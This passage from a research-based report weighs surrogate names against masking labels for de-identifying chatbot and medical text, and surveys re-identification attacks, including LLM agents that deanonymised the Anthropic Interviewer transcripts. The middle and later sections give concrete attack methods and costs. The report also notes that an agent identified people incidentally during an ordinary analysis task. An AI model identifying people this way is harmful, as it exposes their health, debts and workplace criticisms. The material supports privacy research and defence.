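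Other tasks don't need the identifiers. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used three small language models to sort the diagnoses in 250 Spanish case reports into broad groups. Accuracy changed by at most half a point, whether they replaced the identifiers with surrogates from the software their company sells, surrogates from Faker, or asterisks.

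The models also had to identify each patient's age group. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points with asterisks and by 14 to 23 points with Faker, which drew ages at random. With asterisks, a model can still guess the age from the rest of the report, but a false age misleads it. The company's own surrogates changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. But when two of the researchers checked 197 of these surrogates, they agreed that 12 contradicted the surrounding text, for example by not matching the patient's sex or stated age.

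### Labels that keep people apart

Surrogates are useful partly because they let readers tell people apart, and numbered labels can do the same. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of label on reasoning problems set in long stories. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.70 when each person and place had its own numbered label, 0.58 when everything of one type shared a label, and 0.52 when one marker replaced everything. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

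With numbered labels, the model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on questions it had to answer from retrieved documents. Deußer and colleagues didn't test realistic surrogates, so it's unclear how much of that loss surrogates would prevent.

### When the replaced word mattered to the answer

Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, studied when replacing a name or place changes a chatbot's answer. They took 866 opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and three graduate students judged whether replacing each of 1,195 named people, places and organisations would harm the answer. A majority judged that it would for 748 of them, including 92 percent of cities and countries, 75 percent of organisations and 39 percent of people.

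If a user asks for the population of Chicago and a program changes the city to Los Angeles, the answer is useless. Serenari and Lee therefore trained a small model, LOPSIDED, to replace only the items that don't affect the answer. It made about a fifth as many harmful replacements as a method that tries to replace everything. On average, GPT-4o mini graded answers to messages altered by LOPSIDED 9.19, answers to unaltered messages 9.32, and answers to messages with numbered labels 7.29.

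These scores don't reflect the loss of privacy. If a user asks about the law in their own town, LOPSIDED is supposed to keep the town's name, and keeping it counts as a success. Even by its own standard, LOPSIDED failed to replace 8 percent of the items it should have, compared with 3 percent for the method that tries to replace everything.

### How a new town makes good legal advice wrong

LOPSIDED changes a message before the chatbot answers it, while a dataset publisher changes the conversation afterwards. In the publisher's case, the chatbot answered the original details, so its answer may not fit the new ones.

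Suppose Maria adds that she lives in Findlay, Ohio, and asks whether she can record a call with her local bank branch without telling the clerk. The chatbot correctly says yes, because Ohio law requires only one person on the call to agree, and she is that person. The publisher's program then replaces Findlay with Altoona, a Pennsylvania town of similar size. Pennsylvania generally requires everyone on the call to agree, and secret recording there can be a felony.

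| Version | Where Maria lives | Rule in the chatbot's answer | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Findlay, Ohio | One person's consent is enough in Ohio | Learns a true rule |
| Only her address replaced | Altoona, Pennsylvania | One person's consent is enough in Ohio | May notice the mismatch |
| Ohio replaced everywhere | Altoona, Pennsylvania | One person's consent is enough in Pennsylvania | Learns a false rule |
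| Masked | [CITY], [STATE] | One person's consent is enough in [STATE] | Knows that the state is missing |

Consistent replacement usually makes a conversation easier to follow, but it also makes this error harder to notice. A researcher measuring how often chatbots give correct legal advice would count a good answer as a dangerous one because the user's state had been changed. One such conversation in a million would hardly affect a model trained on the dataset, but a program that replaces users' states at random will produce many of them.

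Replacing Maria's town with another one in Ohio would keep the advice correct, but it would also reveal her real state. Since she mentions that the town has 40,000 people, someone trying to identify her would have perhaps a dozen towns to check.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that tries to distinguish a place someone asks about from a place where they live. It keeps Wyoming in a question about the state's tax benefits but replaces it in a sentence about a person who lives there. Maria lives in Ohio and also asks about it, so the program could not both protect her privacy and keep the correct law.

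Jathanna found that queries with surrogates were 95 percent similar to the originals, compared with 82 percent for queries with labels. But this measure compares the queries, not the answers, and replacing Findlay with Altoona would probably lower the score only slightly.

### Names, dates, numbers and public figures

Names also affect what chatbots write. *MAKIEval* (2025), a test of cultural awareness, includes prompts in which a name such as Juan is the only hint of where a person comes from. If a chatbot suggests pierogi because of Maria's Polish surname and substitution then changes her name to Joanna Reyes, the released conversation shows the chatbot suggesting pierogi to someone with a Spanish surname. A researcher studying how chatbots respond to names would draw the wrong conclusion.

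Shifting dates can make a conversation inconsistent with the events it refers to. If a user asks in April 2020 why the shops are shut, and the program moves the date back a year, an answer about the pandemic no longer makes sense. CuratorKIT, the training-data tool, leaves dates unchanged by default because they carry meaning in documents such as contracts. It has a separate setting for medical and legal text, which does replace dates.

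Replacing numbers can make the calculations in a conversation wrong. *CAMP* (2026) describes a system that replaces salaries with random figures in a realistic range, so a chatbot's correct tax calculation for the original salary would not match the new one. Multiplying every amount in a conversation by the same factor keeps the sums right, but it also changes amounts that should stay fixed. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and a factor of 1.1 would turn that into $55.

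Masking numbers can also cause errors. Deußer and colleagues gave a model a question in which the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40. When labels hid the two prices, the model concluded that the euro had fallen, although a person could see that the masked question had no answer.

Replacing a public figure's name can turn a correct answer into a claim about someone else. If a user asks how old Angela Merkel was when she became chancellor and the program changes her name to Helen Marsh, the correct answer, 51, is now about a person who doesn't exist. Replacing an organisation's name can be worse, because the new name may belong to a real organisation. If a user complains about their bank's fees and the program substitutes the name of another real bank, the dataset now contains a false complaint about that bank.

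### Where masking is the better choice

Masking is better when people will read the conversations as evidence about the world, as in research on legal or medical advice, local services, prices and events. Readers can mistake a surrogate for a fact, whereas a label shows them that something is missing. Masking also makes sense when the task doesn't need the identifiers, as Bao and colleagues found with diagnoses.

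Archives that share interviews prefer visible changes. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* recommends marking replacements clearly, logging them and describing them in the dataset's documentation. In its example, an employer becomes "[a local company]" and two friends become "[colleague 1]" and "[colleague 2]". These labels are accurate and still distinguish the two friends. In training slides, the UK Data Service (2023) also warns that removing too much can make data misleading, and suggests controlling who has access instead.

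A publisher that wants surrogates to hide real names that were missed can't put brackets around the surrogates. It can still state in the documentation which kinds of value it replaced, and warn readers not to treat places, dates or amounts as facts.

A publisher can also combine the two methods, replacing names and phone numbers with surrogates and using labels for towns, employers and amounts that affect the chatbot's answers. In Maria's conversation, Joanna Reyes would live in "[a town in a state where one person's consent is enough]". The advice would stay correct, and the label would reveal only that she lives in one of the many states with that rule. As with any label, a town the publisher failed to replace would stand out as real.

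## Whether realistic replacements hide the identifiers that were missed

The main privacy argument for using surrogates instead of labels is that they can hide real identifiers the software missed, an effect called hiding in plain sight. In tests since 2013, attackers found between a tenth and two-thirds of the missed identifiers, depending on how they searched. These results don't support the stronger claim by Callahan and colleagues, in their account of Stanford's hospital notes, that if the software misses a real name, surrogates ensure nobody can see which names are original.

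Removing identifiers leaves the missed ones exposed, even when the publisher releases only a model trained on the text. In *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (2020), Abdalla and co-authors removed the identifiers from 400,000 doctors' notes and then trained word embeddings on them, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. From the embeddings, they reconstructed up to 411 of the 600 full names that the removal had missed. They recommend replacing identifiers instead, because any name an attacker extracts might then be synthetic, which gives the data's owner plausible deniability for each record.

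### Three chances multiplied together

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

risk = P(leak) × P(attacker recognises the leak) × P(attacker gets the text)

The chance that an identifier leaks is one minus the detector's recall. Surrogates reduce only the chance that an attacker recognizes a leaked identifier as real. The chance that an attacker gets the text depends on how the publisher shares it. Ford and colleagues consider British hospital notes that approved researchers read inside a controlled computer system, which stops them from bringing in other datasets. They estimate that a motivated attacker's chance of getting in is close to zero. For conversations that anyone can download, that chance is 1, so the risk is the chance of a leak multiplied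 by the chance of recognition.

The product also applies to a single identifier, while a dataset contains many. At 97 percent recall, 3,000 of 100,000 identifiers would be missed. If an attacker recognised only one in a hundred of those, about 30 would be exposed.

Recognising a leaked identifier doesn't always reveal who the person is. Ford and colleagues give the example of the first name James, which is too common in Britain to identify anyone. A phone number or an unusual full name could identify someone.

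### How likely a visible name is to be real

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular name in the released text is a leak:

P(real) = m·p / (m·p + (1 − m)·q)

Here *m* is the share of visible names that are real, *p* is how common the name is among real people, and *q* is how common it is among the surrogates. Of all visible names, a share m·p are real instances of this name and a share (1 − m)·q are surrogate instances. The formula divides the first share by the sum of the two.

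Suppose 3 percent of the visible names are real, and one person in 100 is called Maria.

| Name in the text | p | q | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, when surrogates are as common as the same names in the population | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Maria, when the program draws evenly from 1,000 names | 1% | 0.1% | 24% |
| A very rare name that is on the list of 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
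| A very rare name that is not on the list | 0.001% | 0 | 100% |

When surrogate names follow real-world frequencies, an attacker learns nothing from seeing the name Maria, and the chance that it is a real name the program missed stays at 3 percent. If the program picks every name with equal probability, a common name is more likely to be real, because the program uses it less often than it occurs among real people.

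In the last row, q is zero, so the formula reduces to m·p / m·p = 1, whatever the values of m and p. A name that the program could not have produced is certainly not a surrogate, though it may belong to a fictional character or a celebrity whose name the publisher kept on purpose. A better detector leaves fewer such names in the text, but each one that remains is still certain not to be a surrogate.

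An attacker can recognize a real surname by its absence from the replacement list only if the list is known, as Faker's is. For example, a list of 1,000 common American surnames is unlikely to include Kowalczyk. Osborne and colleagues plan to let publishers add private names to their program, BRATsynthetic. If one person in 10,000 is called Kowalczyk and the program draws a tenth of its surnames from a private list that follows real frequencies, the chance that a visible Kowalczyk is real falls from 100 percent to 24 percent.

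Matching the population's name frequencies isn't quite enough, because detectors miss unusual names more often than common ones. The *p* in the formula should therefore be the name's frequency among missed names. If the detector misses Kowalczyk four times as often as the average name, a visible Kowalczyk has an 11 percent chance of being real instead of 3 percent, even when the surrogates match the population exactly.

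The rest of the conversation can also help reveal which names are real. Suppose 30 percent of the people who ask for Polish Christmas recipes have Polish surnames, but only 0.5 percent of surrogate surnames are Polish. A Polish surname in such a conversation then has a 65 percent chance of being real. This is another reason to match surrogates to a user's origin when the text already reveals it.

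The formula also shows why surrogates taken from phone numbers reserved for fiction can't hide real phone numbers that were missed. If every surrogate comes from a reserved range, q is zero for any number outside it, so a reader can tell that such a number isn't a surrogate.

### The 2013 pilot

*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) describes the first of these experiments, which used 31 notes from cancer clinics and 50 from family doctors. An automated system had found most of the identifiers and replaced them with surrogates. Two people trained to extract information from medical records and a specialist in medical computing then read the notes. The surrogates concealed about 90 percent of the identifiers the system had missed.

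Carrell and colleagues calculated that detectors with a recall of 94 to 98 percent would leave 99.4 to 99.8 percent of identifiers either replaced or concealed if readers notice only a tenth of the ones they miss. But they called the study a pilot and asked for tests on larger collections and under a range of detection scenarios. The notes also contained average or high densities of identifiers, while most messages to a chatbot contain none.

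### The 2019 parrot attack

Six years later, several of the same researchers tested what a determined attacker could do with software. They replaced the identifiers that a trained detector had found in 800 outpatient notes from a large health system in Washington State, then acted as an outsider who had obtained the altered notes.

The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a detector on those marks and ran it on the other half. Nearly everything marked was a surrogate for an identifier that the original detector had found, and a detector trained on such examples tends to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the original. The identifiers that the new detector left unmarked were therefore probably ones the original had missed too, and the attacker reviewed them by hand. Researchers call this a parrot attack because the attacker imitates the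 publisher's process.

The attacker found 211 of the 310 leaks, or 68 percent. It also wrongly flagged 191 surrogates as leaks, so just over half of the values it flagged were real leaks. A person named in the text could therefore say with some plausibility that a match was a coincidence. This protects the person much less against someone who can check each candidate against other information and discard the false alarms.

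Carrell and colleagues' projection changes when 68 percent of leaks are exposed. A detector with 94 percent recall would protect about 96 percent of identifiers, and one with 98 percent recall would protect about 98.6 percent, both below 99 percent.

### The 2020 test with hostile readers

The group's third experiment again used human readers but gave them a more aggressive task. Four people, two from the institution where the notes originated and two from outside it, searched 100 notes from each of two health care settings for leaks.

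On average, the readers found 27 percent of the leaks, more than double the rate in earlier studies. Only 37 percent of the items they picked were leaks.

| Type of identifier | Share of leaks found | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation names | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Patients' ages | 9% | 37% |

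An age is easy to hide because almost any number fits. Organisation names are harder to hide, perhaps because readers know which hospitals exist nearby and what they do. Employers' names in chatbot conversations may cause the same problem. The insiders found 32 percent of the leaks and the outsiders found 22 percent. Local knowledge therefore helped, but less than software did in the parrot attack.

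In the table below, the last column applies each result to the dataset with 3,000 leaks.

| Experiment | Attacker | Notes | Share of leaks found | Leaks exposed out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Three readers | 81 | About 10% | About 300 |
| 2019 | A copied detector, then review by hand | 800 | 68% | About 2,040 |
| 2020 | Four hostile readers | 200 | 27% | About 800 |

All three experiments used medical notes, which doctors write in a fairly uniform style. Chat users write in many styles and languages, so their missed identifiers could be easier or harder to pick out. The parrot attack is the best guide for a publisher, since anyone who downloads a million conversations will search them with software.

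Unlike an attacker, the publisher knows every surrogate it inserted. It can therefore use the pre-release check for missed card numbers on names too, if a second, different detector marks the names in the finished text.

### A review that put recognition near zero

Ford and colleagues give a much more reassuring estimate in their 2025 review. They call recognising a true leak "nearly impossible" and put its probability close to zero. They base this on two studies, but in one of them, the 2013 pilot, readers recognised about a tenth of the leaks. The estimate also leaves out the parrot attack and the test with hostile readers.

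The other is *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* by Meystre, Shen and colleagues (2014). They replaced the identifiers in the discharge summaries of 86 patients from a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City, then asked 19 doctors who had worked in the same department, in 188 interviews, whether they recognised anyone. Three doctors thought they recognised four of the patients, because of a diagnosis, a treatment or a scan. Any name they suggested was wrong.

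This is good evidence that a busy doctor doesn't recognise a patient from a summary one to three months later. But Meystre and colleagues didn't ask anyone to search for leaked names, so we can't use their result to estimate the second factor in the product. Their doctors also relied on memory, while an attacker can look things up.

Ford and colleagues' overall conclusion is sounder than this estimate. The risk stays low inside a controlled system that few people can enter, even if an attacker could recognise two-thirds of the missed identifiers. For a public dataset, the same calculation with 97 percent recall and the parrot attack's 68 percent recognition rate gives a 2 percent chance that any one identifier is both missed and recognised.

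### Attacks on the surrogates themselves

Some attackers may ignore the missed identifiers and try to work out whom a surrogate stands for. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German cardiology letters, European court judgments, news and other texts in three languages, and emails from the energy company Enron. Each name kept the same surrogate throughout a collection, so an attacker could count how often each surrogate appeared. The simulated attacker compared those counts with a public list of name frequencies. If the most common surrogate stood for the most common real name, the comparison would reveal that name.

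This matching recovered nobody in any of the four collections. Even when Maier and colleagues gave the attacker the true name frequencies of each collection, which a real attacker wouldn't have, the matching identified at most one person per collection. The only names the attacker got right with the public list were ones the detectors had missed.

Few identifiers were missed, because Maier and colleagues combined 13 detectors and replaced whatever any of them marked. In the cardiology letters, one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained. In the court judgments, names remained in 47 of 1,268 documents. An Enron message had a 1.6 percent chance of still naming a person. Emails are the closest of the four datasets to chatbot conversations, and at that rate a million conversations would include 16,000 with a real name. The combined detectors also marked ordinary words as identifiers most often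 in emails, at about 38 percent.

Maier and colleagues then gave a language model one replaced mention and ten candidate names. When the court judgments contained surrogates, the model picked the right person 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they contained labels, it was right 34 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had read about some of these cases in training and could recall the person behind a label, but was misled by the conflicting name when it saw a surrogate.

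That protection is fragile. Replacing each surrogate with [PERSON] produces exactly the labelled version, as Maier and colleagues confirmed character by character. Telling the model how the names had been replaced raised its score from 11 to 16.5 percent. Osborne and colleagues cite a test with short descriptions of 20 celebrities, in which GPT-3 identified none after consistent substitution but 69 percent after a change to the prompt. Neither attack needed a leaked name, so the surrogates had only been a distraction.

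In a related test of SurrogateShield, Jathanna asked a language model to recover the original values from 100 messages containing surrogates, and it recovered none. This is expected, because a surrogate drawn at random carries no information about the value it replaced. The test doesn't measure how well an attacker can spot a value that the software never replaced.

Surrogates can also clash with their surroundings, as when the Vietnamese interpreter's father became Mr O'Brien. Serenari and Lee measured this by training a classifier to tell substituted text from the original, which is easier when the substitution leaves more traces. Their program LOPSIDED left the fewest traces, but partly because it leaves many names unchanged on purpose, which keeps its output close to the original. A publisher who wants to hide missed identifiers needs text that is hard to tell from the original even after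 the program has replaced nearly all of them.

### Why consistent replacement exposes a single leak

Publishers usually want to use the same surrogate for a person throughout, so that readers can follow the conversation. Osborne and colleagues point out that this makes a single leak dangerous. Suppose a conversation mentions Maria six times, and the program changes five mentions to Joanna but misses one. If the context makes clear that all six refer to the same woman, one of the two names must be real.

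A reader can easily guess that Maria, the name that appears once, is the real one. The detector missed either one of the six mentions or five of them. At 97 percent recall, missing one is about a million times more likely if misses are independent.

To spot a missed name beside a synthetic one, a reader has to know that both belong to the same person. This is often obvious in a hospital note, because most of the note concerns one patient. In a conversation about a family, a Maria who is mentioned once might be a sister or a friend. But people also sign letters and quote emails addressed to themselves, and a signature that doesn't match the name in the user's introduction exposes the user.

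Searching the conversation again for every name in the replacement table finds most of these leaks, but misses forms that don't match, such as a misspelled surname or the short form Marysia.

### Redrawing the surrogate half the time

Osborne and colleagues solve this by making conflicting names normal. They call their three ways of replacing a recurring name *Consistent* (one surrogate throughout), *Random* (a new one each time) and *Markov* (a new one about half the time). A Markov chain is a process in which each step depends only on the one before.

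The Random and Markov strategies both routinely give one person several names, so finding two names for a person doesn't show that one of them is real. The strategies differ when the detector misses the same name more than once. Random usually uses each surrogate only once, so a real name that appears twice stands out. Markov repeats surrogates in runs that average two mentions, so a real name that appears twice looks ordinary.

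Repeating a surrogate can create a new clue to which name was missed. If a document reads Joanna, Joanna, Maria, Joanna, the interruption suggests that Maria is the missed name. *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes scattering the repeated surrogates through the document to prevent this.

### How much the strategy reduces leaks

Osborne and colleagues compared the strategies on 3,617 hospital documents about 165 patients, in which they knew the position of every identifier. They simulated a detector that misses a fixed share of the identifiers at random, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and counted the documents with a leak.

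| Identifiers missed | Documents with a leak, Consistent | Documents with a leak, Markov |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 57.7% |

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the miss rate in the second row as 0.5 percent, but the 2022 version gives 5 percent, which simple arithmetic supports. The median document has 224 identifiers that count. At a miss rate of 0.5 percent, it would have about a 67 percent chance of containing at least one miss, well short of 94 percent. At 5 percent, it would almost certainly contain one.

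When the detector missed 5 percent of identifiers, the Random strategy leaked identifiers in nearly every document, and Markov did so in more than half. The best result in the table is for a miss rate of 0.1 percent, which is lower than most publishers' detectors achieve.

The documents were also unusually full of identifiers. Discharge summaries from this hospital repeat the patient's name and record number at the foot of every page, and average 356 such identifiers each. Summaries from MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, average about seven, and their simulated leak rates were much lower for every strategy. Like the MIMIC summaries, most conversations contain few identifiers.

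Simancek and Vydiswaran (2024), in *Handling Name Errors of a BERT-Based De-Identification System*, tested Markov replacement on 400 discharge summaries, using the mistakes of an actual detector. Osborne and colleagues report that the average name leakage rate was 13.1 percent with random replacement and 3.8 percent with Markov replacement. That is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't include consistent replacement, which most publishers use.

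### What counts as a leak

These percentages depend on an unusual definition of a leak. For Random and Markov, Osborne and colleagues count a leak only when the number of missed real identifiers of one type exceeds the highest repeat count of any one surrogate. For Consistent, they count any missed identifier. They reason that a real name that appears no more often than the surrogates is statistically indistinguishable from them.

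That is true for an attacker who only counts. The parrot attack relies on which mentions a copied detector misses rather than on counts. An attacker with Faker's name list can also pick out a surname that isn't on the list, even if that surname appears only once among a hundred surrogates. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their strategy against parrot attacks or language models.

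The definition is also lenient when there are few mentions. If a conversation names Maria twice and the detector misses one mention, the other becomes Joanna and the text contains each name once. This doesn't count as a leak under Markov, but an attacker who tries both names will be right with one of them.

The researchers only count leaks of what they call critical identifiers, such as patients' names, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers. A missed street address, employer, doctor's name or link doesn't count, although a link to Maria's staff page would identify her at once.

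Real misses cluster, unlike the simulated ones, which are independent of each other. If a detector misses the same nickname eight times in one conversation, very few surrogates will repeat often enough to hide it.

The protection also weakens as one person's text accumulates. In a second simulation, Osborne and colleagues calculated that Random can hide 1.015 missed identifiers on average and Markov 2.028. Ten notes with 15 identifiers each and a miss rate of 1 percent contain 1.5 missed identifiers on average, which is too many for Random but not for Markov. Twenty such notes contain three, which is too many for both. Their program works on one document at a time, so it can't adjust for a patient's whole record, and a chatbot user's history can run to hundreds of conversations. In the 2022 version, Osborne and colleagues also advise against relying on detection and Markov replacement to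 release a collection without human oversight.

### What changing names does to information extraction

Programs that extract facts from text might make mistakes if one patient's name changes from line to line. Osborne and colleagues tested this on 3,295 notes about 59 patients from a study of opioid addiction. They used BioBERT, a language model for medical text, after training it further on notes of this kind. The table gives its F1 scores.

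| Task | Original | Labels | Consistent | Random | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Deciding whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Deciding when it happened | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| Deciding whether the note denies it | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.972 |

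None of the differences was statistically significant, even on the second task, which the researchers chose because changing names should hurt performance on it most.

An older program that looks for genetic markers was less robust, giving different results on five of 144 documents. In one, consistent substitution had changed "UAB ER", the emergency room at the researchers' hospital, to "ACH ER", and the program counted ER as the estrogen receptor, a marker in breast cancer. Any surrogate can cause this kind of error, whichever strategy is used to choose it.

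### What it does to a dialogue

A hospital note usually concerns one patient, so a reader can follow it even when the name changes. Chatbot users often ask about what several people did to each other. Suppose somebody writes:

> My sister Ania lent Tom 500 dollars in May. Tom says Ania told him to keep it. Should Ania write to Tom, or should I?

Markov replacement could produce this:

> My sister Grace lent Paul 500 dollars in May. Paul says Lucy told him to keep it. Should Lucy write to Simon, or should I?

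The replacements have turned two people into four, so a reader can't tell who owes what to whom. The chatbot's answer would contain still more names, so a model trained on the conversation would learn from an answer that doesn't fit the question. A name that appears five times has only a 1 in 16 chance of keeping the same surrogate throughout. Osborne and colleagues accept that their strategy breaks the links between mentions of one person, and expect little harm except in tasks that depend on those links. Most conversations about other people do depend on them. Models probably perform worse too, since the one that Deußer and colleagues tested reasoned less well when labels no longer distinguished people from one another.

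Osborne and colleagues propose setting how often the program repeats a surrogate according to how many misses a publisher expects. For conversations, changing the name much less than half the time might be enough. A program could keep Joanna for most mentions but replace a random 3 percent with some other name. If the detector also misses 3 percent, an odd name in a conversation is about as likely to be a decoy as a leak, and 97 percent of the mentions still make sense. Some of the decoys would have to come from a private list, or an attacker could look them up and rule them out.

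## Identifying people from the details that are left in

Even if every direct identifier in Maria Kowalczyk's message is detected and replaced with a surrogate, the message still describes a nurse who works nights, lives in a town of 40,000 and breeds a rare sheepdog. An attacker can ignore the false name, Joanna Reyes, and check how many people fit the other details.

### Multiplying the shares

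Multiplying the population by the share of people who fit each detail gives an estimate of that number. Maria writes about dollars, so she probably lives in the United States, which has about 340 million people. The shares in the table are assumptions.

| Detail | Assumed share | People who fit this detail and those above it | People who would fit without this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse working nights | 1 in 500 | 680,000 | 14 |
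| Town of about 40,000 people | 1 in 50 | 13,600 | 1.4 |
| Breeds this sheepdog | 1 in 500,000 | 0.03 | 13,600 |

The final product, 0.03, is the number of people expected to fit all three details by chance, so there is about a 3 percent chance that anyone in the country besides Maria fits, even though the message doesn't name her town. If an attacker learns the town, perhaps from the name of a local hospital, the chance drops to about 1 in 6,000.

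The last column shows that the dog matters most. If the publisher hides that detail, 13,600 people still fit Maria's description. Hiding her job instead leaves about 14, and hiding the size of her town leaves one or two.

Multiplying assumes that the details are independent, which they rarely are. For example, people in small towns may be more likely to breed sheepdogs. If they are ten times more likely, the expected number of other matches rises to about 0.3, and Maria still has about a three in four chance of being unique.

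A person can be hard to identify even when their combination of details is unique. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together are unique for 87 percent of Americans. But an attacker who knows those three facts still needs a list that links them to a name. In Maria's case, the list might be a breeders' directory, and a local newspaper article might mention her job. If neither exists online, she is hard to find even though her details are unique.

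### From search logs to AI agents

In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters identified one user from her searches. Two years later, two computer scientists matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with named profiles on the film website IMDb.

These attacks took skill and much manual work, which protected most people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated both with AI agents, which are language models that plan their own steps and use tools. In the Netflix test, the agent was given two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. An agent based on GPT-5 picked the right user 79 percent of the time and one based on Claude 4.5 did so 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent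 for the 2008 method.

Search logs are more like conversations, because people type whatever is on their minds. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which users had searched for their own names. From about 1.6 million histories, they chose 40 that looked promising because the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying them linked their names to searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. Because the researchers chose promising histories, the result is weak evidence about the average user.

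Agents can also identify people by accident. In a separate test with constructed records, Claude 4.5 linked a record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. A researcher who only asks an agent to summarise a set of conversations could learn who wrote one of them.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each (Anthropic, 2025). The participants came from crowdworking platforms and included 1,000 people from general occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. All consented to the release of their transcripts, and Anthropic redacted some details.

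Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the scientists' interviews. Claude had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output, and research projects are often distinctive. Li used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for matching publications.

The agent gave its highest confidence rating to seven interviews. Li compared each with the publication by hand and accepted six. Some of the six matched a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author and so identifies the interviewee. A paper with several authors narrows the possibilities to a short list of people. The seventh interviewee's project was probably still under review, but the agent had found earlier papers by much the same team, and that person may be identifiable once the new paper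 appears. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Several participants revealed details gradually as Claude asked follow-up questions, and together these details made the project easy to recognise. Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that people who share information gradually may not realise how much they have shared. A chatbot that asks a user for more context could have the same effect.

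Lermen and colleagues tried a different agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They estimate that they found 50 percent more people than Li did, but stress that nobody can fully verify either figure.

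Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. In a first pass, the agent reported a match with high confidence for 124 of them. Of these matches, 60 were only the published dataset itself, three were businesses, and 61 were named individuals. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each of the 61, and counted a match as verified only if at least three of four runs found the same person.

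| Attempt | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Comparison by hand with the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | Comparison by hand with the person's profile |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Same person in at least three of four runs |

The 43 matches are 3.4 percent of the dataset. Anthropic hasn't published the participants' names, so the matches can't be checked against them. Some may be wrong, because a model that makes the same mistake three times passes the check. The check also drops a correct match that comes up only twice, so some correct matches may be missing. The match rate was higher among scientists than among other workers, and only three of the matches were creative professionals.

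Being identified could hurt these participants. Li notes that some of them doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might not allow. The colleagues they criticised had not agreed to take part in the study.

### Anthropic's reply

Li reported her results to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then updated the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts. It had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

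A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual and that it follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

This reply answers the complaint that Anthropic published without permission, but it is less convincing about what participants thought they were agreeing to. In the general workforce interviews, Claude told participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept that promise, since other people made the attributions, but a participant could easily have taken it as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic has since changed its terms. It writes that it may publish de-identified responses from interviews completed from 23 March 2026, consistent with the choices participants make during the session.

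If the redaction was only a courtesy, the case shows how little protection light redaction gives, but not how much a careful publisher could provide.

### Interviews with a known answer

To measure how often an attack succeeds, researchers need to know who the people in the data are. Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. But people who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who avoid doing so.

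Wen and Li built a larger test, AgentDoxx, from 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. A language model extracted facts about these people from web pages they had linked to, then wrote an invented interview with each person about AI at work, using eight questions modeled on Anthropic's. Wen and Li redacted all personal names and other details that pointed directly to the speaker. For example, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could keep it if the speaker only worked there.

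Thirty people tried to distinguish 50 real interviews from 50 invented ones and were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The invented interviews may still reveal more than real ones, because the model was instructed to include as many of the facts as it naturally could. About half of the extracted facts appeared in the conversation in some form.

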